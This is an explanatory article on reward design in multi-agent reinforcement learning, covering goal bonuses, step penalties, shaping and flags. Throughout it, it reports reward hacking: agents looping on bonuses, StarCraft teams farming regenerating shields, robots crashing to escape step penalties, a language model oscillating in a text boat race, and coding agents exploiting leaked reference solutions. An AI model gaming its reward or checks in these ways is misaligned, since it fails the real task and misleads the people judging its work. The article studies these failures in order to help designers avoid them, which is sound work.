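# Goal bonuses, step penalties and continuous shaping in multi-agent reinforcement learning

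## Rewards for one agent and for a team

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as it can, without being shown the right moves. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change and it receives a reward. Over many attempts, training makes behaviour that earns more reward more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI training, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot earns positive reward for getting closer to that goal and negative reward for breaking the mug.

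Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, where each agent's actions affect the rewards the others can receive. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists warehouse robots, board and video games, autonomous driving and automated trading among the field's applications. In each application, someone has to write the reward as a formula, and several formulas can express the same goal. To get a fleet of robots to their destinations, a designer can reward each robot on arrival, penalise it for every step of delay, reward the fleet once all have arrived, or give a reward for every metre of progress. The fleet can learn quite different behaviour from each formula.

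### How one agent learns

A state is a description of the environment at one moment, such as the positions of all the robots on a warehouse floor. An action is something the agent can choose to do in that state, such as moving one cell forward or waiting. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action, and today it is usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and the horizon is the maximum number of steps it can last.

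The rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on that the agent collects during an episode add up to its return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 counts as about 9.0 if it comes at step 10 and about 7.4 if it comes at step 30. Amato (2024) points out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that γ can equal 1 when the horizon is finite. A task without an end needs a γ below 1. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return, and an optimal policy has the highest value.

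Many training methods search for such a policy by policy gradient. One of the simplest, REINFORCE, plays an episode and then adjusts the parameters ψ of the policy network once for every action a taken in a state s:

ψ ← ψ + α γᵗ G ∇ log π(a given s)

Here G is the return from that step onwards, α is a small learning rate, and the last factor is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely in state s. A high return therefore produces a large update towards the actions that preceded it, whether or not they caused it.

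Single episodes are noisy, and a lucky one can reinforce a poor action. The usual remedy is a value estimate: a second network, the critic, predicts the return V(s) that the current policy will earn from state s, and the update uses G − V(s) in place of G. If the critic predicts 5 and the episode brings 7, the action becomes more likely; if the episode brings 3, it becomes less likely. Actor-critic methods do not even wait for the episode to end. After each step they compute

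δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the next state, and use δ as the verdict on the action just taken. A reward at the goal then influences early steps only by way of the critic's estimates for the states in between. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method of this family, also limits the size of each update. Once the new policy makes an action more or less likely than the old one did by some set fraction, often 20%, the training objective offers no gain from going further.

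### Several agents, one reward or many

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, which the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues calls a stochastic game. *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems* (2025) writes it as a tuple ⟨n, S, A₁…ₙ, R₁…ₙ, s₀, T⟩, with n agents, a set of states S, a set of actions A and a reward function R for each agent, a starting state s₀, and a transition function T. At every step, all agents act at once, T turns the state and their joint action into the next state, and each agent k receives its own reward from Rₖ. Each agent's return thus depends on every agent's policy. Learning therefore has no fixed target, because a change in one agent's policy can change which policy is best for the others.

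Agents have individual rewards when the reward functions R₁ to Rₙ differ, and share a team reward when the functions are all the same. Amato's text covers only team rewards, using a model called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which each agent also sees only part of the state and acts on its own observations. These partial views make a Dec-POMDP harder to solve, and the time needed to solve one optimally grows, in the worst case, roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

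Designers often build a team reward out of individual ones. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) trained teams on a puzzle, giving each agent the sum of all the agents' individual rewards. If one of three robots reaches its goal and earns 10, individual rewards give the robots 10, 0 and 0, while the summed team reward gives each of them 10. The two robots still on their way receive the same signal as the one that arrived, which leads to the credit assignment problem of working out which agent deserved the reward.

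With a team reward, the best joint policy is the one with the highest shared return, but "best" can be defined in several ways when each agent has its own reward. *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems* defines it as the joint policy that maximises the agents' collective reward. Albrecht and colleagues devote a chapter to the alternatives, including the Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, and criteria based on welfare and fairness.

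PPO has two common versions for teams. Independent PPO trains each agent as though it were alone, with a critic that uses only that agent's observations. MAPPO, short for multi-agent PPO, gives the critic the state of the whole environment during training. Its policies still act on local observations, so the agents need no central controller after training.

### Five ways to write the reward

Five forms of reward cover most of what designers use. In the table, Tᵢ is the step at which agent i reaches its goal, d(t) is its distance from the goal at step t, and B, b and c are positive numbers the designer picks.

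| Form | Reward to agent i at step t |
|---|---|
| One-time bonus | B if t = Tᵢ, otherwise 0 |
| Repeatable event bonus | b if the event occurs at step t, otherwise 0 |
| Step penalty | −c if t ≤ Tᵢ, otherwise 0 |
| Completion reward | B if t is the step at which the last agent finishes, otherwise 0 |
| Continuous shaping | d(t − 1) − d(t), added to the other rewards |

Osman and colleagues tried four reward functions on the same task, which makes them easy to compare. In Connector, a grid puzzle, each agent must draw a path from its start cell to its target cell without crossing another agent's path. The first function gave an agent a one-time bonus of +1 on the step at which it connected. The second kept that bonus and added a step penalty of 0.03 for as long as the agent remained unconnected. The third and strictest was a completion reward, which gave every agent +1 only when all of them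 were connected at the same time. The fourth gave each agent, at every step, the negative of its distance to the target in grid cells. This last function is related to the shaping formula in the table, but it penalizes the distance that remains instead of rewarding the distance just covered.

None of the four has a counterpart to the repeatable event bonus. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark built on a video game, does have one. It gives a bonus for damaging enemy units, which teams learned to exploit by collecting it repeatedly.

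One-time bonuses and completion rewards are sparse, meaning they are zero on almost all steps. Shaping is dense because it gives feedback on most steps. The step penalty is also non-zero on almost every step, but it is the same wherever the agent stands, so it doesn't indicate which way to go. A repeatable bonus can be sparse or dense, depending on how often the event happens. A reward spike is a large reward at a single event, with little or no reward before it.

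In practice, designers combine these forms of reward. *Think before Go* (2026) studies robots that must find the spot where a given photograph was taken. At each step, the robot's reward is the decrease in its distance to the spot minus a small constant. It gets 5 more points for being within a metre of the spot and another 5 for also facing within 25 degrees of the right direction. *A Prior Knowledge-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Method Enhancing Autonomous Guidewire Navigation Training* (2026) concerns the thin wires that surgeons steer through blood vessels. Its reward combines a penalty per step, feedback on distance, bonuses for partial progress, and a goal bonus large enough to outweigh all the accumulated step penalties.

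Teams get similar mixtures of rewards. In the multi-target tasks of *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two agents share a reward that adds the distance progress of both agents and a bonus for each new target, and subtracts 0.02 per step and 0.2 for each agent that calls a stop. The bonus is 20 times the share of targets found so far, so with four targets the successive bonuses are 5, 10, 15 and 20.

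### When the reward and the purpose part ways

The formula a designer writes is usually a stand-in for what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the written formula the proxy and the real aim the true reward. Reward hacking, in their sense, is what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward. Their formal definition compares policies in pairs. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

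J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If R₁ is the proxy and R₂ is the true reward, switching from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the first plan at 1 and the second at 2. This proxy is therefore hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks two plans in the opposite order from the owner. A change in the owner's values can make an unhackable proxy hackable. If the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, a proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable. If the kitchen's value rises to 3, the same proxy becomes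 hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, while the owner values the kitchen at 3 and the other two rooms at 2.5 together.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. This condition is strict, but so is the definition behind it, under which two rewards are hackable if they rank any pair of policies in opposite orders. The definition does not include how likely training is to move from the policy that is better under the intended reward to the one that is worse.

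Dharna and colleagues sort actual cases into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the agent scores highly through behaviour that the rules allow but the designer never wanted, so the reward needs to change. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the agent can bypass the task through a bug or missing constraint in the environment, so the environment needs repair.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that by September 2026 more capable models were hacking rewards in more sophisticated ways, the evidence on whether they did so more often was mixed, and nobody had found a robust fix. In one early training run described in *Maco-RL* (2026), agents exploited leaked reference solutions in 12.33% of all attempts at one set of coding tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

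"Goal hacking" is an informal, nonstandard name for a kind of reward hacking in which an agent collects a goal bonus without achieving what the goal stood for.

### Three robots and one passage

Researchers in multi-agent pathfinding have long studied robots that get in each other's way. *Where Paths Collide* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the classic version of the problem, in which each agent has a start and a goal in a shared space. No two agents may occupy the same place at the same time or pass through each other in opposite directions. Planners minimise either the makespan, the arrival time of the last agent, or the sum of costs, the total travel time of all agents. Under either objective, every agent must arrive. Reinforcement learning has no such requirement built in, so how much an arrival matters depends on the reward.

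In a small example, three robots need the same single-lane passage to reach their destinations, and the episode lasts 50 steps. Each robot receives a penalty of 0.1 per step until it arrives and a one-time bonus B when it does. With no discounting (γ = 1), a robot that arrives at step T has a total reward of B − 0.1T, and a robot that never arrives has a total reward of −0.1 × 50 = −5.

If the robots take turns, all three arrive at step 30. If two of them rush, those two arrive at step 10 and the third never gets through, a case of stranding. With B = 10 the returns are:

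| | First robot | Second robot | Third robot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take turns | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Two rush | 9 | 9 | −5 | 13 |

Rushing pays the two robots that do it, at 9 each against 7, although it lowers the total from 21 to 13.

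## Event bonuses and what policies collect instead of the goal

In the passage example, each robot could collect its arrival bonus only once. Suppose the designer omits that limit, so a robot earns 10 every time it enters its destination cell and can keep moving afterwards. A robot that arrives at step 10 and parks has a return of 10. If it instead keeps stepping out and back in, it earns another 10 at steps 12, 14, 16 and so on up to step 50, which adds 20 bonuses and brings its return to 210. The second robot has done nothing more useful, but its policy earns a higher return under the reward as written, so effective training will tend to find that policy.

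### The re-entry loop

With a horizon of H steps, a first arrival at step T and a loop of k steps, the robot collects 1 + (H − T)/k bonuses, rounded down. It loses one bonus for every k steps it delays its first arrival, so it still learns to arrive quickly. The fault is easy to miss because the robot reaches its destination at step 10, is standing on it at step 50, and has a return that climbs throughout training. The looping is visible only in its path between those two steps. Discounting doesn't remove the loop. In a task without an end, the loop is worth b/(1 − γᵏ) at first arrival, where b is the size of the bonus. This is about 50 bonuses for γ = 0.99 and a two-step loop.

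A repeatable bonus also gives the robots a much stronger reason to push ahead of each other. With the one-time bonus, two robots that rushed through the passage earned 9 each instead of 7. If robots can loop after arriving, one that arrives at step 10 collects 21 bonuses and one that arrives at step 30 collects 11. Ignoring the small step penalties, each robot that rushes now earns 210 instead of 110. The fleet's total is also higher when the third robot is stranded (420) than when all three take turns (330).

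A standard small example of this loop is the boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments. The agent earns 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The designers wanted laps around the track, but an agent can earn just as much by stepping back and forth on one tile. Each step costs 1, so a two-step loop still nets 1. A step penalty breaks a loop only if one cycle costs more than the bonus it brings. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained on this reward alone discovers the exploit on its own. The environment also keeps a true score that the agent never sees, and that score stays at zero when the agent steps on and off the tile.

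Language models can fall into the same loop. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the boat race into text and gave it to several models. The prompt described the grid and the possible moves but not the objective or the reward. In one episode GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, entered a two-cell loop after step 36 and stayed in it, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove laps. Over 100 episodes of 50 steps, GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 in visible reward and Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 24.07. The loop gave GPT-5-mini a little reward on every cycle, but it was not the best way to earn reward. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the rewards of several such environments, the visible reward went up but the hidden score did not improve.

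OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there without finishing the race and scored about 20% more than human players on average. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned this on a course with a different layout. Whether an agent can collect a bonus repeatedly depends on the environment as well as on the reward formula.

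*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) describes a benchmark whose default reward gives a team points for damaging enemy units, killing them and winning the battle. The points for damage to a unit's health are limited, because the unit dies once its health runs out. But units of one race, the Protoss, also have shields that grow back, so a team can collect the damage bonus from them repeatedly. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that trained teams let the shields recover and then attacked again, when they could have killed the units.

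*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tracked what this does to a team during training. Three agents controlled Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which fight at close range. The team won almost every battle after a short period of training, but later its win rate fell and became unstable while its mean return rose quickly. The loop had replaced behavior that won battles, and the change would have looked like progress to anyone following only the return.

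### What a one-time flag fixes

The usual fix is a flag that records whether the agent has already collected the bonus in this episode. The agent receives the bonus only if the flag is unset. The robot in the opening example then earns 10 whether it parks or steps in and out, so it gains nothing by looping.

A flag makes the reward depend on the past. A robot one cell from its destination is about to receive 10 if it has not arrived before, and nothing if it has. A critic without the flag in its input must assign both situations the same value, so its prediction falls between the two correct values and is wrong for both. The designer can avoid this by adding the flag to the inputs of both the policy and the critic, or by ending the episode for a robot once it arrives.

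Flags also work for a series of bonuses. *Google Research Football* (2019), a simulated football game for training agents, gives 1 for a goal and offers an optional set of checkpoint bonuses. It divides the opponent's half into ten regions by distance from the goal, and a team earns 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each region. When the team scores, it also receives any checkpoint bonuses it has not yet collected, so the first goal and the checkpoint bonuses always add up to 2, even if the team shot from far out and skipped some regions.

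The checkpoints can still distort a decision. Suppose a team has collected five checkpoints and can either shoot now, with a 30% chance of scoring, or carry the ball through the other five regions and then lose it. If a miss ends the attack, the shot is worth 0.3 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.45 on average, while carrying the ball is worth a certain 0.5 but never produces a goal. The flag caps the reward for advancing the ball at 1 per episode, but that reward can still favor keeping the ball over shooting.

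An arrival flag also gives a robot no reason to stay at its goal, because after the bonus it receives the same reward whether it parks or wanders off. This matters if the robot has to remain in place, for example to unload. A designer could add a completion reward that the robots receive only if all of them are at their goals at the same moment. *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* (2024) instead gives an agent a reward of −0.3 for each step it spends off its goal and 0 for each step it stays there. But a parked agent can block a corridor that others need, so the paper also subtracts 1 from an agent's reward for each other agent it blocks, which makes blocking even one agent worse than moving aside.

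A flag also doesn't stop robots from racing each other, because it limits only how often a robot can collect its bonus, not what the robot does to others on the way. Even without a step penalty, discounting makes an early bonus worth more than a late one. In the passage example with γ = 0.99, the two robots that rush each gain 1.6, while the fleet's total falls from 22.2 to 18.1.

### Soup without value

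The most detailed recent study of misplaced bonuses is *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026). It uses Overcooked-AI, a benchmark based on a cooking video game in which chefs put onions into a pot, cook them, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it. Urgun and Gungor trained two chefs with MAPPO in a layout called Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the chefs and one has to pass onions and dishes across it to the other, who cooks. An episode lasts 400 steps. A delivery earns a reward of 20 only if the soup contains three onions.

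The chefs learned nothing with the delivery reward alone, and their return was 0.0. The benchmark therefore adds bonuses for intermediate steps: 3 for putting an ingredient into a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when one is useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Each bonus goes to the chef who performs the action. The simulator lets chefs start cooking before the recipe is complete, and the bonus of 5 doesn't depend on what is in the soup.

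Chefs trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All 407 were invalid, and 386 of them contained a single onion.

The correct soup still earned the team more than the one-onion soup, even per onion. Counting both chefs together, a one-onion soup brings at most 3 for the onion, 3 for the dish and 5 for the pickup, or 11 in all. A correct soup brings 9 for the onions, 3 for the dish, 5 for the pickup and 20 for the delivery, or 37 in all. But the one-onion soup earns its rewards after a single onion has crossed the counter, whereas the delivery reward needs three onions in the same pot before cooking starts. The chefs probably settled on the wrong soup because the bonuses made it much easier to discover.

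Urgun and Gungor then had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, repair the reward using a diagnostic tool that measures which actions a reward encourages. The tool replays a recorded moment from the kitchen twice. In the first replay, one chef acts while the other stands still, and in the second, both stand still. The gap is the difference in the first chef's reward between the two replays, and a positive gap means the reward favours the action. Under the built-in bonuses, the gap was +5 for picking up an invalid soup and 0 for starting to cook one.

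The repair took two rounds, and the table shows the main steps. Each row is one training run, and all runs used the same random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in a run).

| Reward | Gap for cooking an invalid soup | Gap for picking one up | Return | Invalid soups per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Invalid events penalised | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
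| Shared credit for placing ingredients added | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Pickup gap made negative | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| Supplier also credited for valid soups | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

Penalising both invalid events stopped the chefs from making invalid soups, the only activity they had learned, and they then delivered nothing. Once both chefs received credit for each useful ingredient placed in the pot, the return rose to 110.7, or between five and six proper soups per episode. This version also added a small penalty for holding a dish too early, so this run alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from sharing credit. The pickup gap was still slightly positive, and making it negative barely changed the return.

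Across five training runs with new seeds, the repaired reward averaged a return of 87.2, well below the 128.7 of the run that led to its selection. A simpler alternative kept the built-in bonuses of 3, 3 and 5 but split each one equally between the chefs. It averaged 65.6, even though it still rewarded chefs for picking up worthless soup, and they delivered 1.20 invalid soups per episode, compared with 0.17 under the repaired reward. The 95% interval for the difference in return was −8.8 to 50.3, so five seeds are too few to show whether the repair beats an even split. With twice the training, the repaired reward reached 168.0, but its lead over the even split remained uncertain.

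Urgun and Gungor compared the diagnostic tool with other ways of getting a language model to write rewards. In Forced Coordination, the same model without the tool produced a reward that averaged 37.3. A simpler method, in which the model revises its reward code after reading training statistics, reached 65.1. In a second kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, each chef has their own ingredients and serving counter, and the two share the pots. The tool made little difference there (380.4 with it, 372.1 without) because the unaided model also found the recipe problem. The evenly split bonuses reached only 194.8.

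Their third task was Level-Based Foraging, where two agents on a grid have to load each of three food items together. A hand-written reward for approaching the nearest food gave an agent an average of 0.056 for moving towards its own nearest item when that move took the pair further from an item they could reach together. The repaired reward gave −0.010 for such moves and raised the credit for approaching a common item from 0.031 to 0.086. The agents then collected all the food in 75.3% of episodes, compared with 43.3% under the hand-written reward and 46.0% when rewarded only for the food itself. The hand-written reward sped up learning but did not measurably improve the final result.

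### Who receives the bonus

Two further comparisons in Forced Coordination isolate the effect of sharing credit. In the first, the bonuses stayed at 3, 3 and 5, and only who received them changed. The average return was 65.6 when the chefs split every bonus and 0.4 when each bonus went entirely to the chef who acted.

The second comparison used the repaired reward, which gave 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier on the other side of the counter when the cook put an ingredient into the pot. Urgun and Gungor changed the split to 6 and 0, keeping the team's total the same, and the return dropped by 67.7, to 0.4. Useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. Only the supplier can reach the onions, and it stopped passing them across when it no longer received a share of this reward.

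The return fell in all five seeds in both comparisons, and the 95% intervals for the drops (40.9 to 91.6 and 52.5 to 83.6) are far from zero. This is much firmer evidence than the single runs in the repair table, but it comes from teams of two in one kitchen layout and applies only to training methods that keep individual rewards separate. If both chefs learn from the sum of their rewards, moving 1.5 points from one to the other has no effect on learning. The hand-set even split worked because the designers knew that both chefs had contributed. Other methods, such as difference rewards, try to calculate each agent's contribution.

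The result also shows that a bonus can work even when agents can exploit it. The chefs learned to cook proper soup with evenly split bonuses, which were still exploitable. Penalising the exploit without sharing the credit produced no soup, so in this kitchen the supplier's missing incentive did more damage than the cook's excess incentive.

### A bonus for handing things over

A designer might give the supplier a reason to pass things on by rewarding the act of passing. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, tested this in kitchens with three chefs. One layout, Pipeline, suits an assembly line in which each chef passes items to the next. Chefs trained with MAPPO had trouble discovering this strategy, and their return was 68% below that of a hand-written passing strategy. Handoffs were therefore useful in this kitchen, but the chefs used them too little.

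The added bonus rewarded the team whenever one chef put an item down and another picked it up shortly afterwards. Over 12 seeds, the average return and its standard deviation were:

| Layout | MAPPO | MAPPO with handoff bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 105.1 ± 16.8 | 48.0 ± 47.7 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 176.7 ± 26.9 | 107.7 ± 80.5 |

In Pipeline, the bonus for a useful behaviour cut the return by more than half. Sheng and Paleja attribute the wide spread to two kinds of run. In some, the chefs passed items back and forth to collect the bonus and made no progress with the soup, repeating the robot's re-entry loop with two agents. In others, they largely ignored the bonus. The plain MAPPO runs already included intermediate rewards of 3 for an onion in the pot and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. The experiment therefore shows the harm from one additional, badly chosen bonus, and has no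 runs trained on the delivery reward alone.

Another intermediate reward did help in the same kitchens. Sheng and Paleja trained a model to predict whether a teammate would soon take an action that visibly changes the kitchen, such as moving an object. A chef earned a reward when its action made such a follow-up more likely within the next four steps. The model was trained only on whether the follow-up happened, so a quick series of exchanges did not count as several successes. This reward, too, measures something other than soup. The average return rose to 155.5 in Pipeline and 195.6 in Asymmetric Advantages, though the gain in Asymmetric Advantages is small compared with the variation between runs.

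### Stand-ins and true goals

In these cases, agents mostly exploited smaller, more frequent rewards for things that usually come before success, such as hitting targets, damaging enemies or picking up soup. The cases therefore do not support the claim that large, rare bonuses are the ones that invite exploitation. Agents cannot exploit a bonus in this way if it is given only for the true goal. In Overcooked, chefs can collect the delivery reward of 20 repeatedly, but this is what the designer wants because every valid soup is worth having.

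Repetition therefore creates a loop only when the rewarded event can happen again without the achievement happening again. The robot that keeps re-entering its destination has this problem. The designer wants the robot to be at its destination, but the formula rewards it for entering a cell, and it can enter 21 times while making only one delivery. The goal bonus is a proxy here, though a flag easily corrects it. Potential-based shaping prevents the robot from gaining reward this way by subtracting, when it leaves the cell, the reward added when it entered.

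A reward with several intermediate bonuses contains several stand-ins for the goal, and each can fail separately. Overcooked's bonus for picking up soup was paid whatever the recipe, and its bonus for placing ingredients didn't depend on the supplier. A single final bonus has only one condition, but that condition can also be wrong. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early StarCraft experiments without any shaping, in which the agents' rewards rose as expected. The agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle well. The reward was for winning, and the experimenters had assumed that the trained agents would do the fighting. They fixed this by changing the boundary of the environment.

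Researchers add intermediate bonuses because agents may reach the true goal too rarely to learn from it. Without them, Overcooked's chefs never delivered a soup. NetHack, a dungeon game that Dharna and colleagues discuss, is a more extreme example. Agents reach its final goal so seldom that they learn nothing from a reward for it alone. Researchers commonly train on the game's score instead, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. In foraging, by contrast, agents rewarded only for the food itself ended up doing about as well as those given a hand-written bonus for approaching it. Tasks differ in whether they need a stand-in reward, so it is worth checking before adding one.

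When a stand-in is necessary, designers can tie it more closely to the goal. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) lists two bonuses for passing the ball. One gives 1 for any successful pass, which two players could collect by kicking the ball to each other all match. The other gives 1 only for a pass that leads directly to a goal. *TiZero* (2023), a system trained to play the same game, gives 0.05 for a successful pass before a goal. Such a bonus still needs a limit on repetition, because if every pass in the build-up counted, 20 passes would earn as much as the goal.

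*OpenReward* (2025) tested such a condition on a language model learning to judge long answers using evidence from search tools. The model earned a bonus for using the tools only if its final judgement was correct. It searched too much when the bonus didn't have that condition, and too little when only the final judgement was rewarded. The conditional bonus avoided both problems, but such a bonus can only teach an agent that already succeeds some of the time. The chefs in Forced Coordination never delivered a valid soup without help, so they would never have received a bonus that depended on delivery.

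The football study uses shaped rewards only in the first phase of training, including rewards for staying close to the ball and for assists. In the second phase, it continues training teams with the scoring reward alone, so the earlier bonuses no longer constrain how they play.

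## Step and collision penalties, and when failing early pays

A step penalty, such as the 0.1 per step in the passage example, makes an agent hurry. Discounting also favours early arrival, but a step penalty lets the designer directly set how much reward the agent loses per step of delay.

A step penalty can also speed up learning. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares it with a reward of +1 at the goal, for an agent that keeps a table of the estimated value of every action in every state. The estimates start at zero, and with the goal reward alone they stay there until the agent happens to reach the goal, so it wanders. With a step penalty, actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it tries new actions and reaches new states. Learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states |S| under the goal reward, while on the order of |A||S|² steps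 are enough under the step penalty, where |A| is the number of actions. This argument depends on the table starting at zero, so it doesn't carry over directly to the policy networks that MAPPO trains.

The side effect arises because the step penalty stops when the agent finishes and, in many environments, also when it crashes, falls over or leaves the area. The agent then avoids the penalties it would otherwise have received for later steps.

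### A crash that raises the total

Suppose that in the passage example a collision removes a robot from the episode. The third robot drives into a wall at step 1, pays one step charge and a one-off penalty p, and is gone. The other two then have the passage to themselves and arrive at step 10. The totals are:

- third robot crashes: 2(B − 1) − 0.1 − p = 2B − 2.1 − p
- all take turns: 3(B − 3) = 3B − 9

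The crash wins whenever B is below 6.9 − p. With B = 5 and p = 1 the returns are:

| | First robot | Second robot | Third robot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take turns | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Third robot crashes | 4 | 4 | −1.1 | 6.9 |

The figure of 6.9 is the total step penalty that the crash avoids. It saves the other robots 20 steps each, worth 4 in total, and the third robot 29 steps, worth 2.9. But the fleet also loses one bonus and incurs the penalty p.

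If the robots share the total as a team reward, the crash is the better plan for all of them. With individual rewards, the third robot would do better to arrive at step 30 and earn 2. But the other two gain by rushing, and once they have shut it out, it loses 5 by waiting until step 50 and 1.1 by crashing.

Designers of single-agent rewards often make the goal bonus larger than all the step penalties the agent could accumulate, as in the guidewire study. In this example those penalties come to 5. A bonus of 5.5 satisfies the rule, but crashing still yields more total reward (7.9 versus 7.5) because the rule doesn't account for the delay one robot causes the others. That delay grows with the size of the fleet. A robot that holds up ten others for 20 steps each adds 20 to their combined step penalties.

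Even a robot on its own may get a higher return by crashing if it has not yet learned its task. Suppose it arrives at step 30 with probability q and otherwise wanders until step 50. The expected return from trying is 2q − 5(1 − q), or 7q − 5, while an immediate crash returns −1.1. Trying therefore has the higher expected return only if the robot succeeds more than 56% of the time. Below that rate, training favours crashing into the wall, and a robot that crashes at step 1 gets no further practice at arriving.

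Something like this seems to have happened in a Chinese game of wolves and sheep. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a summary of a Chinese press article in the ChinAI newsletter, reports that a wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 for every second of delay. A failed chase of more than ten seconds therefore lost more points than hitting the rock. After 20,000 training iterations, the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the rock. A designer who goes by Sdust blamed too little training, and with more iterations the wolves did learn to catch sheep. The account is second-hand and includes no data, but it fits the arithmetic, because crashing was the best option for wolves that were bad at catching sheep and stopped being the best once they improved.

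Not every agent gets past that stage. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plots the cost of different policies for balancing a pendulum, in a simulation that ends the episode when the pendulum strays too far. Because ending the episode stops costs from accumulating, the cost has a separate low point at a policy that drives the pendulum out of bounds. An optimiser that starts nearby can settle there. The paper's two remedies are a penalty for termination and an "alive bonus", a positive reward for every step the episode continues.

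### Positive circuits

An alive bonus suits a task like balancing, where the aim is to stay up. In a task with a goal, it can cause the opposite error, where agents delay reaching the goal. If the robots in the passage receive 0.1 for every step without a collision, instead of the step penalty, then the best plan with γ = 1 is to circle and arrive at exactly step 50. A larger goal bonus B doesn't make them arrive earlier. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, circling forever returns about 10, so a robot heads for its destination only if B is larger than that.

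Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a loop of behaviour with a net positive reward. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent can no longer collect reward from the loop, and with γ = 1 and unlimited time, no finite goal bonus can make up for that. An agent in such a loop may never reach the goal, unlike the robot that re-entered its destination to collect the bonus again.

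Knox and Stone were interested in people who train agents by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. Of 46 such trainers in earlier experiments, 45 had given more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone took models of the rewards that 19 of them gave in the mountain car task and trained new agents on each model. In this task, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. With γ = 1, the agents used up their 400 steps without reaching the top on all 19 models, and with γ = 0.99 they did so on 18. Yet on every model the agents collected more reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

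Those trainers had taught agents that considered only immediate reward, so their habits may not have suited a far-sighted learner. In a second experiment, 42 people taught a robot on a grid, with the discount factor γ fixed beforehand so trainers could adapt to it. Success still fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained a positive circuit. Knox and Stone responded by setting γ to 0. The agent then takes whichever action brings the most immediate reward, which works only if a good move earns the most reward at every step.

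Both errors arise because adding a constant k to the reward at every step adds k times the episode's length to the return. If all episodes are equally long, the ranking of policies stays the same, but if an agent can influence the length, a positive k favours long episodes and a negative k favours short ones. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves an extreme version of this for a theoretical agent that knows exactly how its environment works. Death is the worst possible outcome for this agent when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

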